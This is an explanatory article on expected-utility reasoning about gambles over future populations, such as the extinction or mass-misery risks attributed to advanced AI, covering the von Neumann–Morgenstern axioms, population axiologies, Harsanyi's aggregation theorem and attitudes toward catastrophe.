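# Expected-utility gambles over human lives: extinction, flourishing, misery and the choices posed by advanced AI

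## What these gambles are and how expected utility weighs them

Some decisions affect how many people will ever live and how well their lives will go. Such a decision may offer a good chance of a vast and flourishing future, but also some chance of human extinction or of a future in which great numbers of people suffer. Philosophers and economists usually analyse these choices with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which weights the value of each possible result by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, economists and policy analysts normally treat catastrophic risks the same way as mundane ones, although critics have recently challenged this practice in climate policy. Several authors have applied the same calculation to advanced artificial intelligence, which they think could bring either enormous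 benefits or extinction. Much of the disagreement is about what value to assign to a future population, and the rest is about whether a probability-weighted average is a sound guide when one possible result is human extinction.

### A gamble over a trillion lives

Suppose that a planner has two options. One leads for certain to a future of 10¹⁰ (ten billion) good lives. The other has a 60% chance of 10¹² (a trillion) good lives, a 30% chance of extinction with no future lives at all, and a 10% chance of 10¹² bad lives, meaning lives so full of suffering that they are worse than no life. Count each good life as +1 and each bad life as −1, and value a future by adding up the lives in it. Philosophers call this way of valuing populations the total view: a population's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. The gamble is then worth

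0.6 × 10¹² + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10¹²) = 5 × 10¹¹,

which is fifty times the 10¹⁰ of the sure option. A planner who follows the arithmetic accepts a 40% chance of ending up with something much worse than she could have had for certain.

An outcome is one way things could turn out, described fully enough to include everything that matters to the choice. A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses the term in the same sense. The sure option is a prospect with a single outcome at probability 1. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

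Expected value is an average, so it may not match any possible outcome. The online article *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares Charity A, which saves one person for certain, with Charity B, which has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Charity B has the higher expected value, at ten lives saved, although it will probably save nobody. Similarly, the planner's trillion-life gamble has an expected value of 5 × 10¹¹ good lives, but none of its possible outcomes contains that number.

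The 60%, 30% and 10% have to be somebody's degrees of belief. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit can get rough frequencies from weather records, but there is no record of past human extinctions. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that expected utility theory can work with degrees of belief. If a person's preferences among uncertain options meet certain conditions, those preferences fix both a unique set of probabilities and a utility function for that person. The conditions require her attitudes to be consistent, but they don't ensure that her 60% is a reasonable estimate.

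### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The average outcome is an obvious guide for a bet repeated many times, because gains and losses tend to even out, but nobody can repeat a bet on extinction. The encyclopedia's companion entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that the case for expected utility today rests less on the long run than on conditions that any rational preferences supposedly meet. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic list of these conditions, four axioms, in 1944.

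Completeness requires the planner, given any two prospects, to prefer one or find them equally good. This requirement is open to doubt when the options differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing a world where two more people learn to read with one where two more people reach the age of sixty, and a sensible person might have no view about which is better.

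Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence is that a person who violates it can lose money for nothing. She trades A for B and B for C, then pays a little to get A back, so she ends up with what she started with, minus the payment.

Continuity is a condition on how the planner ranks any three outcomes from worst to best, such as mass misery, extinction and flourishing. She must consider some gamble between the worst and the best exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain.

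Independence requires that a possibility shared by two options not affect which one is preferred. Suppose the planner prefers the gamble to the sure option, then learns of an asteroid that has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity whatever she chooses. Her preference should stay the same, since the asteroid adds the same risk of the same outcome to both options. Some rival rules weaken this axiom, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which can give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities.

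Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if a utility function represents them. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that a rational agent prefers the prospect with the higher expected number.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how gambles generate these numbers. A traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

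The planner can build her scale by the same method, with the trillion bad lives at 0 and the trillion good lives at 1. Suppose she finds extinction exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the two, and the sure ten billion good lives exactly as good as a gamble between them with a 50.5% chance of the good lives. These are the answers that the total view would give. Independence lets her replace the 30% chance of extinction in her original gamble with a 30% chance of the 50–50 gamble, because the two are equally good. Half of the 30% goes to flourishing and half to misery, which leaves a 75% chance of flourishing and a 25% chance of misery. The sure option is only as good as a 50.5% chance of flourishing, so she must prefer the gamble. Any prospect can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility.

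### What the numbers mean

The theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no preference. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. "Fifty times as good" therefore has no meaning on a bare utility scale. If we add 10¹¹ to every outcome in the standing example, the sure option scores 1.1 × 10¹¹ and the gamble scores 6 × 10¹¹. The gamble still ranks higher, but the ratio falls from fifty to between five and six. The original factor of fifty makes sense only because the total view supplies a natural zero, a future with nobody in it.

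The theorem also does not imply that utility equals welfare or the number of lives. Beckstead and Thomas distinguish two theories. Expected value theory ranks prospects by the expected value of their outcomes, where value may be something independently measurable, such as total welfare. Expected utility theory requires only that utility rise with value, and it may rise more slowly than value. A person who would rather save ten lives for certain than face even chances of saving nine or eleven violates expected value theory if each life counts the same, but she can still satisfy all four axioms.

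This freedom can reverse the verdict on the trillion lives. Suppose the planner's utility is the tenth root of the number of good lives, and the negative of the tenth root for bad lives. The sure option then scores 10. A trillion good lives score about 15.8 and a trillion bad ones about −15.8, so the gamble scores 0.6 × 15.8 − 0.1 × 15.8, or roughly 7.9. She takes the sure option without violating the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Other utility functions have a ceiling that no number of extra lives can exceed. The fifty-to-one verdict follows from the axioms only with the further premise that utility is proportional to the number of lives.

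The theorem also gives no way to compare one person's utility with another's. Two travellers with identical preferences over Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff may care about the choice to very different degrees. One may be thrilled to go to Cardiff, while the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Adding up welfare across many people's lives requires a common measure, which individual preferences do not provide.

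### Break-even probabilities

Because the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, it is convenient to set extinction at 0, flourishing at 1 and mass misery at −m, where m measures how bad misery is compared with how good flourishing is. On the total view, m is 1 if the two populations are the same size and each bad life is as bad as each good life is good. It rises to 10 if the bad lives are ten times as bad, or if there are ten times as many of them.

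Consider a gamble that leads to flourishing with probability p and to misery otherwise. Its expected utility is p − (1 − p)m. This exceeds the 0 of certain extinction when

p > m/(1 + m).

The chance of flourishing must be above 50% for m = 1, above 91% for m = 10, and above 99% for m = 100.

If the alternative is a sure future worth s, somewhere between extinction and flourishing, the gamble has to beat s instead of 0, and the condition becomes

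p > (s + m)/(1 + m).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of the good outcome at which the gamble is as good as the sure option. Some values follow.

| Badness of misery (m) | Sure extinction (s = 0) | Sure option at 1% of flourishing (s = 0.01) | Sure option at half of flourishing (s = 0.5) | Sure option at 90% of flourishing (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% | 75% | 95% |
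| 10 | 90.9% | 91.0% | 95.5% | 99.1% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The column for s = 0.01 fits the planner's choice, because ten billion lives are 1% of a trillion. On the total view, a sure option of that size gives her hardly more reason for caution than extinction would. The sure option starts to matter when it is a sizeable fraction of what she could win. The highest chance of misery she can accept is (1 − s)/(1 + m), so halving the gap in value between the sure option and flourishing halves that chance.

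The same method applies to the standing example, which has three possible outcomes. The gamble's expected utility is 0.6 − 0.1m, which exceeds the sure option's 0.01 as long as m is below 5.9. At m = 10 it is −0.4, which makes the gamble worse than certain extinction. The choice therefore depends heavily on how the worst lives compare with the best, a comparison people seldom make explicitly.

The formula can also be used to infer m from a planner's stated preferences. If she says she would need a 91% chance of flourishing to choose the gamble over certain extinction, then m = p/(1 − p), or about 10. If utility is taken to be only a record of preferences, this is all that "m = 10" means, and she cannot use the formula to decide, because it only returns the answer she put in. She can use it to decide when m comes from another source, such as a judgement about how bad the worst lives are.

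### Any chance of hell

Some people hold that no chance of heaven could justify any chance of hell. If heaven is flourishing, hell is mass misery and the alternative to gambling is extinction, they prefer extinction even when the chance of heaven is 99.9999%, and at any other probability short of certainty. This preference violates continuity, which requires that some probability of heaven short of certainty be enough to justify the gamble.

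Someone who refuses a one-in-a-million chance of hell can still obey all four axioms, provided that her m is at least 999,999. Any finite list of such refusals is consistent with some finite m. She violates continuity only if she would refuse at every probability above zero, and it is hard to know that about oneself.

The standard argument for continuity appeals to ordinary behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many people who say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a minute risk of death. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) object in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* that the example shows only that taking such a risk can be reasonable, whereas the axiom requires that refusing it be unreasonable. They also consider the reply that a person who always refuses such risks forgoes a large sum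 over the years to avoid a total risk that may still be very small. They answer that a single refusal can be sensible even if always refusing would be foolish. The argument from repetition is even weaker for a choice that humanity faces only once.

A more troubling argument for continuity proceeds by small steps. The philosopher Larry Temkin described a series of incomes that falls from over a million dollars a year to nothing, one dollar at a time. At each step, a good enough chance of gaining a dollar seems to make up for a risk of losing one. The series could also consist of futures, from a trillion good lives down to a trillion bad ones, each worse than the last by a single life. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that Temkin's proof assumed expected utility theory, which directly implies continuity, and they supplied a better one. Their proof starts with an acceptable gamble that risks a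 small loss, then replaces that loss with an equally good gamble that risks a slightly larger one. Repeating this produces a compound gamble that is exactly as good as the second-best outcome in the series but carries some risk of the worst. With five outcomes and even odds at every step, that risk is one in eight.

Someone who wants to keep her absolute refusal has to reject a premise. She can deny that equally good prizes are always interchangeable in a gamble. She can deny that small gains always compensate for small risks. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that this premise is the faulty one, and they compare it to the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something less. Or she can deny that small steps ever lead from a good future to hell, on the grounds that one of the steps must be infinitely large.

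If misery has a value of minus infinity, a prospect with a 1% chance of it and a prospect with a 99% chance have the same expected value, so expected utility gives no reason to prefer the first. A lexical ranking avoids this by comparing prospects first by their chance of misery and using their other merits only to break ties. Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have defended a theory of this kind as a formal version of the precautionary principle. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the theory is hypersensitive to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, but its defenders dispute this.

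Under a strict lexical ranking, trivial differences in probability can also decide a choice. Suppose one option has a 5% chance of hell and otherwise leads to extinction, while another has a 5.0000001% chance of hell and otherwise leads to heaven. The ranking favours the first. Almost every real option carries some chance of mass misery, so a planner who ranked prospects this way would spend nearly all her effort comparing tiny probabilities of the worst case, and flourishing and extinction would almost never affect her choice. A very large but finite m would preserve most of her caution while still letting those outcomes count.

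### Ways of valuing a population

The figure of 5 × 10¹¹ depends on the total view, which is one of several rival population axiologies. A population axiology, as Greaves defines it in *Population axiology*, ranks states of affairs that may differ in how many people ever live and in who those people are.

The total view gives each life a number for its welfare and adds up the numbers. The average view uses the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Greaves and Ord write that, other things being equal, the continuation and expansion of humanity are extremely important on the total view but relatively unimportant on the average view.

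Critical-level views, as the philosopher Thornley describes them, subtract a fixed positive amount from each life's welfare before summing. Adding a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds that amount, called the critical level.

Person-affecting views count only effects on people who exist anyway, so on these views creating happy people adds no value in itself. They build on the intuition that adding people is morally neutral if it doesn't benefit those already living. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome, 1996) examines this intuition.

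The total and critical-level views are additive in the sense used by Tarsney and Thomas in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, meaning that each life's contribution doesn't depend on what other lives there are. On the average view, a life's contribution depends on how well everyone else fares. All of these theories face serious objections, and Greaves notes that a series of impossibility theorems explains why. The theorems show that, for various sets of intuitively compelling conditions, no population axiology can satisfy every condition in the set.

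## From risks to individuals to a sum over lives

The fifty-to-one verdict on the trillion-life gamble depends on the assumption that a population's value is the sum of the welfare in it. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi argued for summing from premises about risk. He proved that, under a few modest-looking conditions, the overall ranking of risky prospects must follow a sum of how good they are for each person. His theorem covers a fixed set of people, but later work extended it to cases where the number of people depends on what happens, as in any gamble that could end in extinction.

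### Harsanyi's premises

Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* states the theorem's three premises in terms of what is better and worse. First, for each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for her obeys the axioms of expected utility. Second, the ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms. Third, if every person has a better prospect under one option, that option is better overall. This third premise, called ex ante Pareto, connects the individual rankings to the overall one. The theorem needs a slightly stronger form of it, in which a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for somebody.

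These premises imply that overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. An example with one coin toss and two people, Ann and Bob, shows why. Each has utility 1 if they receive some benefit and 0 if they don't.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Lottery | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Favouritism | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |

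Together and Lottery both give Ann an even chance of the benefit, and both give Bob an even chance. Ex ante Pareto therefore makes them equally good overall. Write V(a, b) for the overall utility of an outcome in which Ann has a and Bob has b. Since the overall ranking obeys expected utility,

½V(1, 1) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(1, 0) + ½V(0, 1).

If we set V(0, 0) to 0, this becomes V(1, 1) = V(1, 0) + V(0, 1). Helping both people is worth as much as helping Ann alone plus helping Bob alone.

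Smaller benefits work in a similar way. A benefit with utility 0.5 is as good for Ann as an even chance of the full benefit, and the choice between them makes no difference to Bob, so V(0.5, 0) is half of V(1, 0). The same reasoning for other amounts and other people gives

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where each u is a person's utility and each w is a positive weight. Nothing in the premises makes the weights equal. For that we need a further condition of impartiality, under which swapping Ann's and Bob's positions makes no overall difference, and we need a common scale on which to compare their utilities.

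### Fair lotteries and equal outcomes

The economist Peter Diamond published the best-known objection to the theorem in 1967. Suppose the benefit is a donated kidney that Ann and Bob need equally, so the outcome is equally good whichever of them gets it. Lottery then has the same expected utility as Favouritism. Yet many people think the planner should toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness and risk attitudes* (2023) that this judgement violates state dominance, the condition that two prospects are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state of the world. Expected utility implies state dominance, so anyone who agrees with Diamond seems to have to give up expected utility for the overall ranking.

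Broome replied that the table fails to distinguish Bob missing the kidney after a fair draw from Bob missing it without ever having had a chance. Once the planner describes the outcomes fully, she can prefer the coin toss and still obey expected utility theory. If she also counts unfair treatment as a loss to Bob's own welfare, her preference is consistent with the weighted sum as well.

Bradley and Stefánsson accept part of this reply, but they think it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether anyone can do so without contradiction. If a planner invented a new description for every awkward preference, no preference could violate the axioms. Their own proposal treats a chance of the kidney as itself a good, and each increase in that chance adds less value than the last. If an even chance is worth 0.6 to each patient and a certainty is worth 1, the coin toss produces 1.2 in total,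 while giving the kidney to one patient outright produces 1. This proposal still sums the good of individuals, but it gives up expected utility for both the individuals and the planner. It also implies that a planner who maximises total good should sometimes give a larger chance to the patient who is more tolerant of risk.

Diamond's objection matters less for extinction than for allocating kidneys, because it concerns how a planner divides chances among people with competing claims. Extinction would kill everyone alive, so each of them faces the same risk of it.

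Egalitarians have a separate objection: the theorem treats Together and Lottery as equally good, even though Ann and Bob are certain to end up equal under Together and unequal under Lottery. Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, discuss a rival rule based on work by Marc Fleurbaey. The rule replaces each unequal outcome with the equal level of welfare that would be just as good, then takes the expected value of those levels. If outcomes are ranked by the sum of the square roots of people's welfare, an outcome where one person has 1 and the other has 0 is only as good as one where both have 0.25. Lottery then scores 0.25 and Together scores 0.5.

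This rule violates ex ante Pareto. If we added a little welfare to every outcome of Lottery, both people would have better prospects than under Together, but the rule would still favour Together. Its defenders answer that Ann and Bob each consider only their own chances, while the planner also knows that one of them is certain to end up worse off than the other. This answer has some force, but it requires the planner to choose the option that gives both people worse prospects.

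### Utility and welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The utilities in his sum are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are derived from how people rank gambles, and Sen and Weymark saw no reason to think that these utilities measure welfare.

Suppose Ann's life could go badly, moderately well or very well, with welfare of 0, 50 or 100 on some independent scale. Suppose also that the moderate life is exactly as good for her as a gamble with a 70% chance of the very good life and a 30% chance of the bad one. On a scale from 0 to 1, her utilities are then 0, 0.7 and 1. Raising her from bad to moderate adds 0.7 to the sum of people's utilities, while raising her from moderate to very good adds only 0.3, although her welfare rises by 50 each time. A rule that adds up these utilities looks like prioritarianism,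 the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off.

Harsanyi didn't see the point of the distinction. He replied that Sen would still rank policies by adding up the same utilities, and that refusing to call them welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi failed to grasp the objection but had good reason to resist it. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" had no fully precise quantitative meaning. People could say that one life was better than another, but there was often no fact about whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, there was no independent scale of 0, 50 and 100 for Ann's utilities to contradict, and Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to make the word precise.

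Broome had defended a related position in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. He argued that we get our notion of an amount of good from how we weigh differences in good against each other, and that we weigh them this way when we compare a possible gain with a possible loss. Someone who shares Sen's confidence in introspection can still reject both replies, because she thinks she can tell directly that Ann's two improvements are equal and does not accept that the ranking of gambles determines whether they are.

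Greaves concedes that even if each person's utilities match that person's welfare, the theorem by itself supports only a weighted sum of welfare, in which some people could count for more than others.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi's theorem takes the probabilities as given, but people disagree about the probability of extinction. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin showed that ex ante Pareto is much less plausible when people disagree about probabilities. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor country that could have a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, which they dislike. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience while leaving the old way of life intact. Mongin calls this agreement for conflicting reasons spurious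 unanimity and argues that it gives an outside funder no reason to build.

Suppose a project will lead to either rapid change or none. Modernisers assign utility 1 to rapid change and 0 to none, and traditionalists do the reverse. Each group is 90% confident that it will get what it wants, so each expects a utility of 0.9 from the project. Abandoning the project would give each group 0.6 for certain, so both prefer to go ahead. But total utility is 1 if the project goes ahead, whichever future follows, and 1.2 if it doesn't. A planner who gives the groups equal weight should therefore abandon the project, whatever probability she assigns to rapid change.

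Mongin had also proved a general impossibility theorem in 1995 about combining the rankings of people who differ in both probabilities and utilities, when the observer combining them must obey Savage's version of expected utility. No consistent ranking satisfies the strong form of ex ante Pareto, and under a weaker form the observer has to adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Most writers respond by giving up ex ante Pareto.

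A milder response is to apply the principle only when people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities. This avoids the impossibility, but Mongin found that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and tell nobody what they saw. An observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Each person thinks the other probably drew black, so each answers "odd" only after drawing white. If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white and be certain that the total is even, although both people think it is probably odd.

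Greaves's formulation in terms of what is better for each person avoids this problem. The planner can evaluate everyone's prospects using the single set of probabilities best supported by the evidence, then apply ex ante Pareto to the results. The weighted sum follows as before, but the principle no longer rests on what people actually want. If a whole population favoured a gamble on its own survival but disagreed about the odds and about which outcome would be good, its unanimity would not show that the gamble was good for anyone.

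### People who may never exist

Ex ante Pareto compares how good two prospects are for the same people, so Spears and Zuber define it only for prospects in which the same people are certain to exist. The running example falls outside this definition because a typical possible person might never exist. She has a 1% chance of a good life under the sure option. Under the gamble, she has a 60% chance of a good life, a 10% chance of a bad one and a 30% chance of never existing. Applying the principle to her would require deciding which prospect is better for her. Many philosophers think there is no answer, since if she never exists, there is nobody for whom things have turned out worse.

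In 1998 the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proved a theorem that avoids the question. As Spears and Zuber restate it, most of the axioms are familiar. The overall ranking obeys expected utility, small changes in welfare never cause jumps in value, and it doesn't matter which individual has which life. An outcome that is better for everyone in a fixed population is better overall. In at least one case, adding a life at some level of welfare leaves the world exactly as good as before. The distinctive axiom is existence independence, under which the comparison of two outcomes doesn't depend on whether unaffected people exist. A planner who accepts it can decide about the future without finding out how many people lived in the distant past.

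These axioms imply that the value of an outcome has the form

φ( Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(c)] ).

Here uᵢ is the lifetime welfare of person i and c is the critical level. The function g can give extra weight to people who are badly off. The total view results if g and φ are straight lines and c is zero. But φ, which applies to the whole total, can be curved, and then the planner need not be neutral about risks to the number of lives. One permissible φ is the tenth root, which earlier led her to keep her ten billion lives. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2003) later developed versions of Harsanyi's result for uncertain prospects whose populations vary.

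### How the curve disappears

Adding ex ante Pareto to these axioms is enough to make φ a straight line, even though ex ante Pareto applies only to fixed populations. Suppose g is a straight line, c is zero, and Ann and Bob are both certain to exist. They can each have a welfare of 1 for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance that both get 3 or both get 0. The gamble is better for both, since it gives each an expected welfare of 1.5. But a planner who ranks options by the expected tenth root of total welfare scores the sure option at about 1.07 and the gamble at about 0.60, so she refuses the gamble. To respect ex ante Pareto in all such cases, she has to be risk-neutral about total welfare when the population is fixed.

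Under the same formula, two lives at a welfare of 3 are as good as six lives at a welfare of 1, because only total welfare matters. Her attitude to gambles over how well people live therefore determines her attitude to gambles over how many people live. If φ is linear in how well people live, it is also linear in how many people live.

Spears and Zuber wanted to reach this conclusion without assuming ex ante Pareto, which egalitarians reject. They proved three theorems that all lead to the same family, expected critical-level generalized utilitarianism. It ranks prospects by the expected value of Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(c)], without applying a further curve to the sum.

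One of the theorems takes risk neutrality as an explicit axiom, so ten billion lives at some level of welfare must be exactly as good as an even chance of five billion or fifteen billion lives at the same level. Combined with a stronger form of existence independence, this removes φ. Spears and Zuber regard the axiom as weak because many rival theories also satisfy it, including the average view, which does so because it gives no weight to the number of lives. But a theorem that assumes risk neutrality will do little to persuade a reader who doubts it. The axiom also covers only populations larger than zero, though Spears and Zuber note that this includes cases of extinction if the population is everyone who has ever lived.

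Another of their theorems starts from an axiom about who gets a chance of existing. Suppose one possible person would have a welfare of 2 and another a welfare of 1. A planner can give one of them a 1/2 chance of existing and the other a 1/4 chance. The axiom requires her to give the larger chance to the person who would have the better life. This requirement applies regardless of who else would exist in the same circumstances, so the value of adding a life cannot depend on how many others there are. That rules out a curved φ, under which an extra life would be worth less in a crowded future than in an empty one.

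The remaining theorem uses a substitute for ex ante Pareto, based on how society would rank a person's prospects if she were the only person who existed, rather than on what is good for her. If every member of a fixed population has a better prospect by this ranking, the social prospect is better. Spears and Zuber also require that whether an extra risk-free life is worth having not depend on the prospects of people it doesn't affect. Without this requirement, mixtures of the average and critical-level views would remain possible.

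### From one person's chances to a trillion lives

*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) derives the overall ranking from a single ranking of prospects for an individual, without assuming that the overall ranking obeys expected utility. When the population is fixed, the individual ranking can be any ranking, including an incomplete one or one that treats some harms as infinitely bad. When the population varies, it must also cover prospects that include never existing and satisfy a mild condition called Omega Independence, which says that adding the same chance of nonexistence to each of two prospects doesn't change which is better.

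To see how their axioms work in the running example, suppose there are a trillion possible people, ten billion of whom will exist if the planner takes the sure option.

Under an axiom called Two-Stage Anonymity, it doesn't matter which ten billion people get the good lives, even if chance decides. The sure option is therefore as good as choosing ten billion people from the pool at random, which gives each possible person a 1% chance of a good life.

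Anteriority is the axiom that two social prospects are equally good if each person's own prospect is the same in both. The random choice is therefore as good as a 1% chance that all trillion people exist and a 99% chance that none do.

Under Reduction to Prospects, if everyone faces the same prospect and is sure to share the same fate, the overall ranking must match the individual one. The planner's choice now depends on whether, for a single possible person, a 1% chance of a good life is better than a 60% chance of a good life combined with a 10% chance of a bad one.

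Suppose the individual ranking obeys expected utility, with a good life at 1, nonexistence at 0 and a bad life at −1. The sure option is then worth 0.01 and the gamble 0.5, so the gamble is worth fifty times as much, as it was when the planner added up lives. Other individual rankings lead to other population views. If nonexistence is equal in value to a life at some positive level of welfare, the result is a critical-level view. A ranking that considers only how well a person's life would go if she exists leads to a form of the average view.

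The derivation's weak point is that it must compare existing with never existing, a comparison many philosophers reject. One remedy is to read the individual ranking as a ranking of worlds that contain at most one person, much as Spears and Zuber do in their last theorem. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) take a related route to the total view in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*. They combine a dominance condition across states of the world with one across individuals, and derive expected utility for society instead of assuming it.

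If a planner adds up lives without an outer curve, n lives at the same level of welfare are worth n times as much as one, however she arrived at that sum. A more sharply curved g can make a bad life count for enough that she refuses the standing gamble, but the second half-trillion good lives are still worth as much as the first. The dispute between Harsanyi and Sen is also about the scale on which a single life is measured, so settling it either way would leave the total proportional to the number of equally good lives.

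A planner who prefers a certain ten billion lives to a 1% chance of a trillion must reject one of the axioms in McCarthy and colleagues' derivation. Anteriority is the easiest to doubt. It implies that Together and Lottery are equally good, which egalitarians deny. It also implies that the certainty that some people in the pool will live is no better than a small chance that everyone in it will.

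## Is a chance that everyone dies worse than certain deaths of a few?

Anteriority implies that only each person's own prospect matters. In one disaster, there is a 10% chance that all 8 billion people die, and otherwise nobody does. In another, it is certain that 10% of people, chosen at random, will die. Expected deaths are 800 million in both cases, and everyone faces the same 10% risk, so Anteriority implies that the two disasters are equally bad.

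Adding up the expected utilities of existing people gives the same total for a 10% chance that all 8 billion die as for the certain deaths of 800 million. If surviving is worth 1 to each person and dying is worth 0, and everyone is equally likely to be among the 800 million, each person has an expected utility of 0.9 and the total is 7.2 billion in both cases. Some economic models of AI risk rely on this equivalence.

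The calculation leaves out grief. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) recounts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must choose among four aircraft, one of them defective. Each member has the same chance of survival however they divide up, but if they fly together, almost certainly none will be left to mourn the others. Grief makes the certain deaths of 10% of humanity worse for the people now alive than a chance of extinction, because extinction would leave no mourners.

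Future people make a much larger difference. Suppose that 10¹² good lives will follow if humanity survives, and that losing 10% of the present population would not reduce that number. The 10% chance of extinction then carries an extra expected loss of

0.1 × 10¹² = 10¹¹ lives,

which is 125 times the 800 million expected deaths. On the total view, a shared risk of about 0.08%, or one in 1,260, would already be as bad as the certain deaths. This verdict needs no special aversion to catastrophes, because each life still counts equally. It does need future lives to count, which person-affecting views deny.

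### Spreading risk and avoiding catastrophes

Many people also feel that deaths are worse when they come all at once. Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as a preference for less spread in the number of deaths when the expected number stays the same. The opposite preference is catastrophe acceptance. They give the example of the US president and vice-president, who don't travel together. If each flight had a 10% chance of crashing, a shared flight would have a 10% chance of killing both. Separate flights would have an 18% chance of killing exactly one and a 1% chance of killing both. Expected deaths are 0.2 either way, but a catastrophe-averse planner would book separate flights.

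The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this attitude conflicts with a preference for sharing risk equally. A case with two people shows why. Suppose the planner's utility depends only on how many of Ann and Bob die, with the first death costing 1 and the second costing d. She can leave all the risk with Ann, who then dies for certain, or give each of them an independent 50% risk. One death is expected in both cases. Leaving the risk with Ann costs 1. Sharing it brings a 50% chance of one death and a 25% chance of two, so the expected cost is

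½ × 1 + ¼ × (1 + d) = ¾ + d/4.

The expected harm of sharing the risk is below 1 only if d is below 1, so a planner who prefers to share it must think that the second death adds less harm than the first. If she is also catastrophe averse, she must prefer one certain death to an even chance of none or two. The expected harm of that gamble is (1 + d)/2, which exceeds 1 only if d is above 1, so she cannot have both preferences.

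The proof assumes that Ann's and Bob's risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) objects that this assumption limits the proof's relevance. If a coin toss decides which of the two dies, they face equal risks, but there is no chance that both die. Likewise, if a randomly chosen 10% of humanity is certain to die, everyone faces the same risk, but there is no chance of extinction.

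However, Keeney's planner could not rank the coin toss above Ann's certain death, because one person dies either way and the planner's utility depends only on the number of deaths. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) removed this limitation with a utility model that includes the fairness of both the process and the resulting deaths.

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether people are catastrophe averse or catastrophe accepting. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked respondents to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk of death for each member. Most were catastrophe averse, with 100 of 118 approving the certain death. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 respondents chose the independent risks. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger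 and Treich tabulate, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

Some of this apparent acceptance of catastrophe may be a concern for fairness. In another of Keller and Sarin's problems, a health officer could share a scarce serum equally among 100 islanders, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal shares. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal shares make the number of deaths more variable. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 to 3.00, so the respondents were probably reacting to the unequal treatment. Most of the surveys concerned fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are weak evidence about attitudes to extinction.

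### Judging the final distribution

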